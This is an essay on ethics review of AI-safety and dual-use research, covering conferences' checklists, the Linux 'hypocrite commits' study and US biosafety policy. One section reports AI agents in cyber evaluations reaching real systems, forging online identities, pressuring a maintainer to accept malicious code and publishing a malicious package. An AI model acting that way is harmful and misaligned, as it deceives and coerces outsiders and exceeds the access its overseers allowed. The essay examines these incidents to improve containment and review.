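The researchers were probably right about the review. Grading simulated chemistry is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the grades are information about the models, just as virologists who check a benchmark's answers are not its subjects. A small complication is that the researchers also report how closely each annotator agreed with the automatic judges. On experiment design, the correlations were 0.82 for one annotator and 0.58 for the other. The lower agreement may well be due to errors in the automatic judging, but the figures are not very anonymous because the acknowledgements thank two people by name for annotating.

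It is less clear whether the labmates had to be paid. NeurIPS requires "appropriate compensation" for research participants and at least the local minimum hourly rate for crowdsourced or contract work. The first rule applied to the labmates if they were participants, but perhaps neither rule did if they were colleagues helping out.

Now suppose that the 60 texts are a chatbot's answers about suicide, and the annotators are two first-year students in the same laboratory. The team could give the same answers on the checklist, because the grades would still be about model outputs and the students would still have volunteered. But it is harder for students to refuse a request from the person who will write their references.

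The ethics guidelines for the 2026 security symposium run by USENIX, a computing association, count the research team among the people a study may affect. Authors must explain how they considered their colleagues' wellbeing, what they did about the risks, and which risks remained. Authors should also make clear that the most junior team members could make decisions that were right for them. For example, a team might let members switch tasks without giving a reason, or have someone outside the project ask for volunteers.

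Besides distress, researchers risk being wrongly suspected. USENIX gives the example of a researcher who collects data from dubious websites at home, leading their internet provider to draw false conclusions about them. A red-teamer who spends an afternoon asking a commercial chatbot about nerve agents from a personal account faces the same risk. The chatbot's provider sees only the questions, and might close the account or report it. The research team can easily provide a separate account and a letter explaining the work.

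A team that hires contractors can break the pay rule without meaning to. At 20 cents an answer, someone expected to grade 60 answers an hour would earn $12, but if the answers are long or upsetting and take two minutes each, the real rate is $6 an hour. The minimum also depends on location. The handbook sets it by the region where the work is done, while the checklist's guidance refers to the country of the "data collector". If that means the research team's country, a Swiss laboratory hiring annotators abroad would owe them far more than under the handbook's rule.

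### Owners and users of live systems

Many safety tests run on systems that belong to someone else. A team that has edited a model might want to compare it with a commercial chatbot, which it can reach only through the company's servers. USENIX treats this as an experiment on a live system, and its guidelines specifically include services that provide access to non-public models.

The team should first work out how the test could burden the company and its customers. A few thousand questions use very little computing, but if they are all about growing viruses, they may set off alarms that somebody has to investigate. USENIX counts that effort as a burden.

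Other tests could affect customers directly. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, such as a web page, hoping the assistant will follow them. A researcher who plants such instructions on a public page to test one assistant may also affect anyone else whose assistant reads it. Putting the page on a private server avoids this and tests much the same thing. USENIX expects researchers to look for such alternatives, even when they take more work, and to scale experiments down. Authors must then justify the method they chose and report the risks they could not remove.

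Users can be at risk even when the system works normally. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites Encore, a project that measured internet censorship and raised concerns about the safety of users in countries with repressive governments. A measurement that is harmless on the researcher's own computer can make a user in such a country appear to have committed a crime.

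USENIX does not forbid breaking a service's terms. If an experiment violates them, the authors should at least have assessed their own risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate in their circumstances, but they may leave the details out of the paper. This leniency makes sense because a company could otherwise prohibit safety testing in its terms, and only testers it had approved would publish results. But the terms may also protect the company's customers, so a team that ignores them should still check whom those terms protect.

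USENIX also warns authors not to rely on precedent, because a similar experiment in the past may have had more benefit when nobody knew the answer, or less risk when fewer people used the service.

### The Linux "hypocrite commits"

Anyone can propose a change to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers, by sending it to the developers who maintain the relevant part. Such a change is called a patch. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether these maintainers would notice a security flaw introduced by a patch that also fixed something minor. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

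According to IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that accepted their paper, the maintainers received five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three contained deliberate flaws, and the maintainers accepted none of those, though not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws. The fourth was valid, and the fifth was unrelated to the study and sent from one of the addresses by accident. The conference reported that the valid patch entered Linux, but according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), all four of the study's patches were stopped at review.

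The paper's four reviewers scored it in the top 5 percent of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Because all the reviewers wanted to accept the paper, the committee did not discuss it at its online meeting.

Objections began in November 2020, when the researchers posted their abstract on Twitter. The conference chairs asked them to consult their university's IRB, months after the experiment had finished. The IRB concluded that the study was not human subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

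The researchers did interact with the maintainers, so whether the IRB was right depends on whether the information they collected was *about* the maintainers. Sending maintainers flawed code to see whether they catch it looks more like testing hospital staff on a procedure than asking them to describe the procedure. But the researchers could describe the experiment as a study of a review process. The conference later found that they had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment, though its own committee never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects.

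In April 2021, the same research group submitted another set of patches. They were poor, and the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman assumed that the experiment was continuing. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he complained that the group's professor was "playing around with the review process". He announced a ban on contributions from the whole university. The University of Minnesota maintains that these later patches were honest attempts to fix bugs, but by then the maintainers had little reason to believe it.

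Linux developers then had to re-review 435 changes associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. That took far more of their time than the original patches had. The ban also affected people at Minnesota who were not involved in the experiment. The researchers apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission", in a letter quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*.

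The conference's whole programme committee then investigated. It judged the study against the Menlo Report, a 2012 US Department of Homeland Security guide to ethics in computer research that also covers people affected by a study who are not its direct subjects. The committee concluded that the researchers had violated the autonomy of such people, whether or not the maintainers counted as human subjects. It also found that an experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced results at least as good with much less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. IEEE S&P then announced an ethics review committee for the following year.

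Some people thought the reaction excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff will click, and objected to invoking the Nuremberg Code over a bad patch. Another replied that somebody senior approves those emails, and that staff accept monitoring when they take the job. By that standard, which seems right, the size of the trick mattered less than the fact that nobody entitled to speak for Linux had agreed to it. Explaining the experiment to a senior maintainer in a few emails beforehand might have solved most of the problem, though some secrecy towards the other maintainers would have remained.

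The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* allow anyone to study public code and public mailing lists, subject to ordinary research ethics, but require research on developers to be opt-in. Under these guidelines, sending developers a patch counts as interacting with them.

### AI agents that reached real systems

Five years later, an AI agent tried something similar on another open-source project, but no researcher had planned it. An agent here is a language model that can act by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action on the live internet that the institute had not approved.

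UK AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and pressured one of them to approve the code, according to Scientific American.

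The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That is reassuring about the code, but critics of the Linux study set a lower threshold for harm. They counted a reviewer's wasted time, and by that standard the agent slightly harmed the maintainer it pressured.

The activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. UK AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it, so the delay seems to have been in noticing it. The institute is also unsure how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people. The Minnesota researchers knew they were, which makes their conduct worse. But the maintainers couldn't tell the difference, and they had no say in either case.

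On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The British incident had ended two days before the disclosure, so UK AISI could not have learned from it in time.

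Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems were off limits. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, this led the model to mistake the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

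This explanation is plausible, but it also reflects best on Anthropic's model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, puts more weight on the model's behaviour. In its view, the model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The two explanations suggest different changes to the model, but both suggest changing the test so that containment doesn't depend on the model correctly guessing what is real.

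### What a review could ask beforehand

In both the Linux case and the agent tests, other people examined the ethics after the experiment was over. The chairs of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, had already found this unsatisfactory. In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they argue that the time to make ethical decisions about a study is when researchers are designing it, as they normally do when they go to an IRB. A team testing AI agents has no participants and so may have no such appointment. If somebody had reviewed the agent tests in advance, they could have asked:

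- What physically prevents the agent from reaching the internet? Telling the agent that it has no access doesn't count. Someone on the team should try to get out before the agent does.
- If the task requires some internet access, which sites may the agent contact, and can it open accounts, send messages or publish code there?
- Do the instructions describe the test environment accurately and say what is off limits?
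- Who is watching while the agent runs, including at weekends, and does an unexpected outside connection stop the run automatically?
- Which outsiders would the agent be most likely to encounter if it got out, and who will warn them and clean up afterwards?

The first and fourth questions apply to any escape, whatever the agent does next, so a reviewer could have asked them without predicting that an agent would invent people and pressure a maintainer. UK AISI's own specialists did not anticipate behaviour that severe, and a general ethics committee is unlikely to have done better.

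An agent that can use only a few imitation websites may perform worse than it would on the real internet, so tighter containment could make a dangerous model look safe. Researchers can reduce this problem by building better imitations, much as the Linux researchers could have used a simulated project. For tests that need the real internet, reviewers would have to decide whether the extra realism justifies the risk to people who can't refuse it.

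Some escapes were probably hard to foresee before the summer of 2026, but they no longer are. The USENIX guidelines encourage researchers to admit unexpected harm and document it for others. They also call it unethical to recognise a possible harm in advance, run the experiment anyway, and then write up how others might avoid it. A team that now gives a capable agent a hacking task and an open connection would find it hard to claim that harm from an escape was unexpected.

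### Review for the sake of the AI

Some philosophers would also protect the AI system itself. In 2019, John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed oversight committees for AI research, modelled partly on those that review experiments on animals, though they expected the committees to approve all the AI research of the time. Animal committees weigh the possible suffering of animals, which can't consent, against the value of the research. Supporters argue that if an AI system might have experiences, somebody should weigh its possible suffering in the same way before researchers run thousands of tests that threaten or deceive it. The main objection is that a committee might not be able to tell whether the system has experiences. Animals share much of our biology, whereas a language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. The committee would also have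 to decide whether to count the model as one subject or each of its runs separately, and the right answer is unclear. Delay could also lead to human deaths if the postponed test would have found a dangerous flaw.

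## What do conferences require, and what can they enforce?

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences, where volunteers review submissions. If no IRB has looked at the invented team's unlearning project, those volunteers may be the first outsiders to ask about misuse.

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Papers that raised ethical concerns went to a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics. That year, final acceptance of such a paper was "contingent on the positive assessment" of these reviewers, according to Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, quoted in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*.

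The compulsory section lasted one year before the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, replaced it with a checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Authors could now write about negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, which the old section had not. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impacts, but a team short of room still had to choose between discussing misuse and reporting more of its results.

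In 2021, NeurIPS also made its ethics reviewers advisers, who could comment on a paper but not reject it. Only the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In its retrospective on that year, NeurIPS compared ethics review to asking an outside expert about a technical problem. Ethics reviewers and program chairs have the same powers in 2026.

### The current rules

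The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted the guidelines in its *Research Ethics* from the NeurIPS code of ethics. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language processing, runs a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its checklist for authors, the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has its own code of ethics.

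Computer security conferences have a separate tradition. ACM CCS, one of the largest, follows the ethics policy of the 2026 USENIX symposium. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) has since changed that policy for the 2027 symposium.

In the table, "desk rejection" means rejection without a full review.

| Venue | What authors must write | Names dual use? | Who reviews it | Sanction |
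|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist with short justifications | Yes | Ordinary reviewers, plus ethics reviewers for flagged papers | Desk rejection for a missing checklist; program chairs can reject in extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, except in position papers | No, but reviewers can flag "inappropriate potential applications" | Ordinary reviewers, then ethics review for most kinds of flag | Possible desk rejection for breaking the author instructions |
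| ICLR 2027 | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics; a statement of up to one page is optional | No, but mentions "potentially harmful insights" | Ordinary reviewers | Rejection at any point for violating the code |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist and a limitations section; an ethics section is optional | Yes | Ordinary reviewers, then ethics chairs, who send some papers to an ethics reviewer | Desk rejection for systematic gaps or misleading answers; rejection on ethical grounds |
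| USENIX Security 2026 | An ethics appendix of up to one page | No, but covers innovations with good and bad outcomes | Ordinary reviewers | Desk rejection for a missing or inadequate appendix |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No ethics text; an appendix is strongly encouraged | No, but refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | Ordinary reviewers | Rejection on ethical grounds |
| ACM CCS 2026 | An ethics section if the paper raises ethical concerns | No, but mentions societal impact | Template names nobody | Template names none |

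ICML's entry combines several documents. Its call for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report results, exempts them from the impact statement that ICML otherwise requires. The statement doesn't count towards the page limit. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows desk rejection for any breach of the call or the author instructions.

Only NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review use the words "dual use". ACL Rolling Review defines the term broadly, covering the benefits and harms of a tool when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it.

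The examples a venue gives probably matter more than whether it uses the term "dual-use". ACM CCS requires an ethics section for papers that raise concerns, "such as those involving human subjects, user data, or real-world vulnerability analysis". The invented project involves none of these, so a busy author who mistakes the examples for a complete list might leave the section out.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS

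Suppose the invented team submits its unlearning paper to NeurIPS and plans to release everything, including the sorted list of papers about dangerous viruses. The paper would go through these steps:

1. The team submits the paper with a completed checklist. Without one, NeurIPS would reject it unread.
2. Ordinary reviewers judge the science. The review form also has a question about whether the authors have dealt adequately with negative societal impact. One reviewer is worried about the list and flags the paper for ethics review. The area chair, who manages the reviews of a group of papers, could also have flagged it.
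3. An ethics reviewer joins the people assessing the paper. In 2026 the main period for this work was 6 to 20 July, and NeurIPS asked volunteers to take up to five papers each. Late requests could arrive until 13 August.
4. The ethics reviewer considers whether the worry is valid, whether there are others, and whether the team's precautions are sufficient. A paper doesn't have to remove the risk completely, according to guidelines that NeurIPS issued for 2024. Here the reviewer might recommend gated release, so that only people who meet stated conditions can have the list.
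5. The team reads the comments and replies. It can't submit a revised paper at this stage, so it can only promise to restrict the list.
6. The area chair weighs the ethics comments along with the scientific reviews and makes a recommendation. The ethics reviewer has no vote that could block the paper. The program chairs could reject it on ethical grounds, however good the science is, but NeurIPS describes this as rare and reserves it for gross violations.
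7. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the team prepares the final version. The conference doesn't reveal publicly that somebody flagged it, and the team can decide whether to publish the ethics review.

Besides the formal power to reject, conferences put pressure on authors through ordinary review scores. NeurIPS reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 to 6. Under the scoring guide, a paper can get a 5 or 6 only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and incompletely addressed ones are among the example reasons for a 2. A reviewer with ethical concerns can therefore reduce a paper's chance of acceptance without involving an ethics reviewer or the program chairs. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being frank about possible harm, so a team shouldn't lose marks merely for admitting that its work is dangerous.

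The weakest point is the promise in step 5. NeurIPS expects authors to update the final version in response to comments, but its handbook doesn't provide for an ethics reviewer to read that version or check who can download the list. NeurIPS can later investigate, withdraw a paper's publication status and inform the authors' institutions, but only if someone notices that the team has broken its promise.

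Serious cases have been uncommon. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reports that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37 percent of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77 percent. The 2022 review confirmed ethical issues in only 31 submissions, according to that year's *Reflections* (NeurIPS, 2022). It classed the issues as minor in two submissions and serious in 25. In the other four, they were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

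Four papers is about one in 2,700 submissions that year. We can't tell from this small number whether authors were behaving well or reviewers were missing problems. For an author, though, ordinary rejection seems a far greater risk than rejection on ethical grounds. Even the few authors whose papers NeurIPS has rejected for gross violations received guidance, relevant citations and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

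### What "not applicable" leaves unanswered

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and add a sentence or two of justification. In the 2026 version, NeurIPS spreads the ethical matters over five questions:

- Question 9: does the research conform to the NeurIPS code of ethics?
- Question 10: does the paper discuss positive and negative societal impacts?
- Question 11: does it describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse?
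- Question 14: does it give the instructions and pay for crowdworkers or human subjects?
- Question 15: does it describe the risks to participants, and any IRB approval?

The invented team can truthfully answer "N/A" to questions 14 and 15. It can't answer "N/A" to question 10, where that means the work has no societal impact, because the project aims to make it harder for people to get help with dangerous viruses. For question 11, "N/A" means that the paper poses no high risk of misuse from released data or models, which the team would struggle to say about its list.

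The answers also change independently. If the team asks ten virologists to take the benchmark, it has to answer questions 14 and 15 properly, but its answers to 10 and 11 stay the same. If it drops the virologists and releases neither the list nor the edited model, it might reasonably answer "N/A" to question 11, but its answer to question 10 would still have to discuss the effects of publishing the method.

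A team that answers "N/A" to every question states, at question 9, that it hasn't read the code of ethics.

Other venues also treat human-subjects approval as a separate matter. ACL Rolling Review says that a board's approval doesn't remove the need to discuss societal impact. ACM CCS describes approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient to show that a study was ethical. USENIX warns in its 2026 guidelines that IRBs "are not expected to understand computer security research well".

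The checklist makes misuse hard to overlook but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. The team could fully satisfy the checklist by answering "no" to question 11 and explaining that it is releasing the list openly so that other researchers can reproduce the work. To challenge this, a reviewer would have to decide that the explanation was inadequate and flag it.

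Publishing checklist answers puts some pressure on authors. NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, though publication was voluntary in 2021. ACL conferences introduced a similar rule starting with EMNLP 2025, a conference on empirical methods in language processing. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if others could see their answers. This is plausible, but public answers may also encourage authors to copy wording that reviewers have already accepted.

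Under the code of ethics behind question 9, NeurIPS doesn't accept research whose "primary goal" is to make weapons more lethal. That test depends on purpose, so dual-use safety research almost always passes it. Even the MegaSyn demonstration would probably pass, because its purpose was to warn people.

The other provision depends on what a result makes possible. NeurIPS strongly discourages work that "could be used to deny people rights", including rights to speech and privacy. Read literally, this covers the team's unlearning code, which a censor could use, as well as translation, speech recognition and most other language technology. NeurIPS doesn't ban such work, which seems right for wording this broad, but it leaves reviewers to decide when the possibility is serious.

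### ICML's allowance for speculative risks

ICML requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, and to explain their decisions. It accepts that other risks may fall outside a paper's reasonable scope, particularly those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Authors need not address these "comprehensively".

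Such an allowance is reasonable because almost any improvement to language models could help a propagandist a little. If every paper had to address that possibility, thousands of authors would write the same paragraph, and reviewers would soon stop reading it.

Steering shows where the limit might fall. Suppose a paper introduces a better way to find a concept's direction, and the authors test it by making answers more or less formal. Somebody could use the method to build a chatbot that flatters a dictator, but they would have to collect examples of flattery and compute a new direction. That misuse is remote from anything in the paper, so the allowance seems to apply.

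If the authors test the same method on honesty, the allowance no longer applies. Anyone can make the model less honest by changing the sign of one number, and the authors would probably do this to check that the direction worked. The method is just as general as before, but the misuse is not speculative, so ICML's guidelines would require the paper to discuss it.

Authors have a slightly perverse incentive to demonstrate their methods on innocuous concepts. A team that uses formality as its example has less to explain than one that uses honesty, even if both release identical code. A reviewer who suspects that a team chose its example for this reason can ask what happens when someone applies the code to a more worrying concept.

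The invented unlearning project needs a different answer for each way someone could misuse it. One risk is that someone restores the deleted knowledge. The team can't rely on the allowance there, because that risk is directly associated with the method and other researchers have already measured it. The team can't rely on the allowance for the list of hazardous papers either, because the list isn't a general-purpose method and ICML expressly includes data collection and use among the sources of risk that authors should consider.

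Censorship is the hardest case. Unlearning is a general-purpose method, so a censor could use it, but would have to supply a new forget set. The risk is foreseeable, since researchers warned about it in print in 2023. A reviewer could still call it speculative, because a government that runs its own chatbot has simpler ways to block an answer. A few sentences on the subject would probably satisfy ICML.

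NeurIPS might expect more, because it uses a different test: whether there is "a direct path" from the work to a negative application. Under question 10, NeurIPS gives the example that a paper on improving the quality of generated images or video should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks doesn't need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. Replacing the unlearning team's virology papers with newspaper reports is a short and obvious step, so the path to censorship looks fairly direct.

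Both tests depend on whether authors can imagine how their work could be misused. The MegaSyn researchers had worked in drug discovery for years without thinking of misuse. ICML requires a reasonable effort, so authors aren't automatically excused because they didn't think of a risk. But ICML's reviewers mostly come from the same field as its authors and may have missed the same risk.

### What counts as a substantial issue at ACL venues

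ACL Rolling Review names dual use as an ethics concern, but it screens papers before giving them a full ethics review. A reviewer or action editor (a role similar to area chair) first flags the paper and gives a reason. The ethics chairs then quickly assess the paper and assign an ethics reviewer if they agree that it needs more attention.

The filter exists partly because people flag papers carelessly. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, complained that most flags came with no real justification, and sometimes with "None" in the box for it. Other reviewers flagged papers just because they had no ethics section, which isn't compulsory. (A limitations section is, and ACL Rolling Review will desk-reject a paper without one.)

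Alikhani and Prabhakaran also tell reviewers that a dataset on a sensitive topic, such as misinformation, doesn't need a full review just because it may have dual use. Their two examples of what might justify one are work with marginalised communities and material that could traumatise the people labelling it. Both are sensible, but they concern people close to the study. A reviewer who relied on those examples alone could pass the invented team's list of virology papers, because it involves no marginalised community and wouldn't traumatise anyone.

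If the list reaches an ethics reviewer, the reviewer has to decide whether it raises a "substantial ethical issue". ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines this as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. The standard protects authors from reviewers with unusual opinions, but it also makes a practice harder to challenge as it becomes more common. If ten groups have already released lists of hazardous papers, an eleventh list is within the norms, even if it is the first that would be useful to an attacker.

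The role of ethics chairs is also a little unclear. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, Li and Ducel's compilation of advice from several ACL committees, recommends limiting ethics chairs to ethical issues in the "execution" of the research. Taken literally, that would exclude most misuse, much as the long-range-effects clause does for an IRB. But it also lists dual use among the issues for ethics reviewers to consider, so the contradiction may just come from combining different texts.

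According to Li and Ducel, about 4 percent of ACL submissions have received a full ethics review, and each review needs only one reviewer. They suggest choosing someone from a different country than the authors, because a reviewer may face pressure from their own institution or government. This would be particularly useful for a paper on censorship.

Under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, the ethics chairs make recommendations to the program chairs. ACL Rolling Review reserves the right to reject papers whose authors break the ACL code or don't adequately address legitimate ethical concerns. Reviewers and area chairs can also recommend rejection on ethical grounds, and Li and Ducel don't want an ethics committee to discourage them from doing so.

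Ethical and technical decisions can be hard to separate. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* reports that two papers at a joint ACL conference in 2021 were recommended for rejection on ethical grounds, but the conference had rejected both on technical grounds before the ethics process finished. A count of ethical rejections would therefore miss both.

### The USENIX reversal

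USENIX had the strictest writing requirement in the table, but dropped it after the 2026 symposium. For that symposium, every paper needed an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", which normally contained a stakeholder analysis listing the people the work may affect and how. The chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or under the wrong name. Authors also had to attest that they believed the research was ethical and that their next steps, including those after publication, were too. The invented team's attestation would have covered its plans for the list.

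The call for the 2027 symposium, which USENIX revised on 7 July 2026, makes the appendix optional but "strongly encouraged". Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every submission, including the implications of the research, and USENIX can reject papers on ethical grounds. If authors don't discuss ethics adequately, reviewers may ask them for more information.

USENIX gives no reason for making the appendix optional. Elsewhere in the call, it says that it expects most papers to use established approaches and to need only limited ethical analysis, leaving substantial effort for new or serious risks. That expectation is consistent with the change.

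The change appeals to authors whose work carries little risk. A compulsory page about the ethics of a slightly faster encryption routine takes time to write, and reviewers learn nothing from it. Reviewers who have to read many such pages may also pay less attention to the one about risky work.

But under the 2027 rule, authors have to decide whether their paper needs the appendix. The invented team might leave it out, reasoning that unlearning is an established approach, that its data is public and that it had no human subjects. A reviewer would then have to think of the list's other readers. The 2026 rule would have required the team to identify the people its work might affect, and somebody might have thought of those readers while doing so.

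For 2027, USENIX still requires a separate appendix on open science. Authors must use it to explain why they can't share an artefact, but they no longer have to explain in writing why sharing one is safe. A team that wants to avoid extra writing will find it easier to release an artefact than to withhold it.

It is too early to know how authors will respond. The first papers under the new rule were due on 25 August 2026, and USENIX will announce its decisions on 3 December. The 2026 policy still applies at ACM CCS, which adopted that edition by name.

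### What a rejection can't undo

A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but it usually can't stop the authors from publishing it elsewhere. Both NeurIPS and USENIX let authors post a public preprint during review. The invented team could put its paper, code and list online on the day it submits. If an ethics reviewer then recommended restricting the list, people might already have downloaded it.

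Submitting a paper to ICLR can make it public. In its code of ethics, ICLR reserves the right to reject work that violates the code and to refuse its presentation at any point. But after the submission deadline, ICLR doesn't let authors delete a paper. If they withdraw it, ICLR reveals their names and keeps the paper on a public page. ICLR also releases rejected papers and their reviews, so a review explaining why the team's list was dangerous could be published with the list.

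NeurIPS keeps a rejected paper private unless its authors choose to release it. If the team has posted nothing elsewhere, it can still drop the list after the reviewers object. At ICLR, the team would have to decide before the submission deadline, without reviewer feedback.

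## Which institutions review research for misuse of its results?

Conference reviewers see a paper after the team has done the work, and an IRB isn't supposed to consider what others may later do with the results. In biology, however, the US government has had policies since 2012 for reviewing dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning research whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

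Concern about the misuse of research results predates the policies for reviewing it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, date the current debate to 2005, when researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Late in revising their paper, the researchers added a statement that the work would help to protect public health. In 2012, two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air among mammals. Restrictions on publishing the bird flu work lasted only a few months, but a federal funding freeze continued until 2017. In both cases, the danger was to the public rather than to research participants.

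### What triggers a DURC review

The policy that the United States Government (2024) issued in May 2024, since replaced by a newer one, shows in detail how such a review works. It classed research as dual-use research of concern (DURC) if the work could yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security.

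The policy divided the research it covered into two categories. An experiment belonged to Category 1 if it met three conditions:

- It used a listed agent. The list took in the toxins and pathogens that the US already regulates most tightly, all pathogens in the highest risk group, and most of those in the next group down.
- Experts would expect it to produce at least one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape detection.
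- The institution or the funding agency judged that the research was DURC.

Category 2 covered experiments likely to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that an experiment has made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. The 2012 bird flu work is a clear example.

An outcome counted if experts thought it had a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. This standard is easier to apply than ICML's exception for speculative risks because it specifies whose expectations matter.

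### Who does the review

For example, a university laboratory might have applied for a federal grant under the 2024 policy to find out which mutations help a bird flu virus infect mammals. The lead researcher would first have assessed whether the project might fall into either category and told the funding agency. If the agency judged the science favorably, the university's institutional review entity (IRE) would then have checked the researcher's assessment.

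An IRE had at least five members, who together had to understand biosafety, dual use and ways of reducing risk. An IRB's members don't need this expertise. The university could set up a new committee, adapt its existing biosafety committee, or use a committee run by a neighbouring institution or a company.

The IRE and the researcher would next have weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a risk mitigation plan. The experiments could not have started until the funding agency had approved the plan and decided that the benefits justified the risks. Because this was a Category 2 project, a panel from the agency's parent department would also have reviewed it. The panel would have had to be satisfied, among other things, that no safer method would answer the same question equally well.

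A risk mitigation plan covers how the researchers will run the experiments and communicate their results. The 2024 policy stated that a DURC finding didn't necessarily mean the researchers should abandon the project or keep it secret. If an IRE thought not publishing was the only workable precaution, it could ask the funding agency for advice.

After approval, the IRE had to review the plan at least once a year, and the researcher had to send the agency progress reports (twice a year for Category 2). A researcher who ignored the plan could lose the grant and put the university's other life sciences funding at risk. NeurIPS has no comparable check on whether authors keep the promises they make to its ethics reviewers.

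### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They also had to arrange for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in any of seven listed ways.

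The replacement took more than 14 months. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project only has the potential to become such research, an agency may fund it after a new national body, independent of the researchers and their institution, has reviewed it and made a recommendation.

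The new policy requires researchers to ask whether work with any biological agent, rather than only those on a list, could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to "significant negative societal consequences". The government describes this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The change should cover dangerous work on agents that nobody thought to list, but it also gives researchers more room to decide that their own work is harmless.

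Checks on those decisions are therefore stricter. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. No one audits close to that share of the "N/A" answers on conference checklists. Researchers who find that ongoing work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

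The risk mitigation plan survives, with a narrower purpose. It must include changes to the experiments that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The safeguards it may contain include:

- strict cybersecurity;
- limits on who can enter the laboratory or handle materials;
- controls on transfers of technology and intellectual property;
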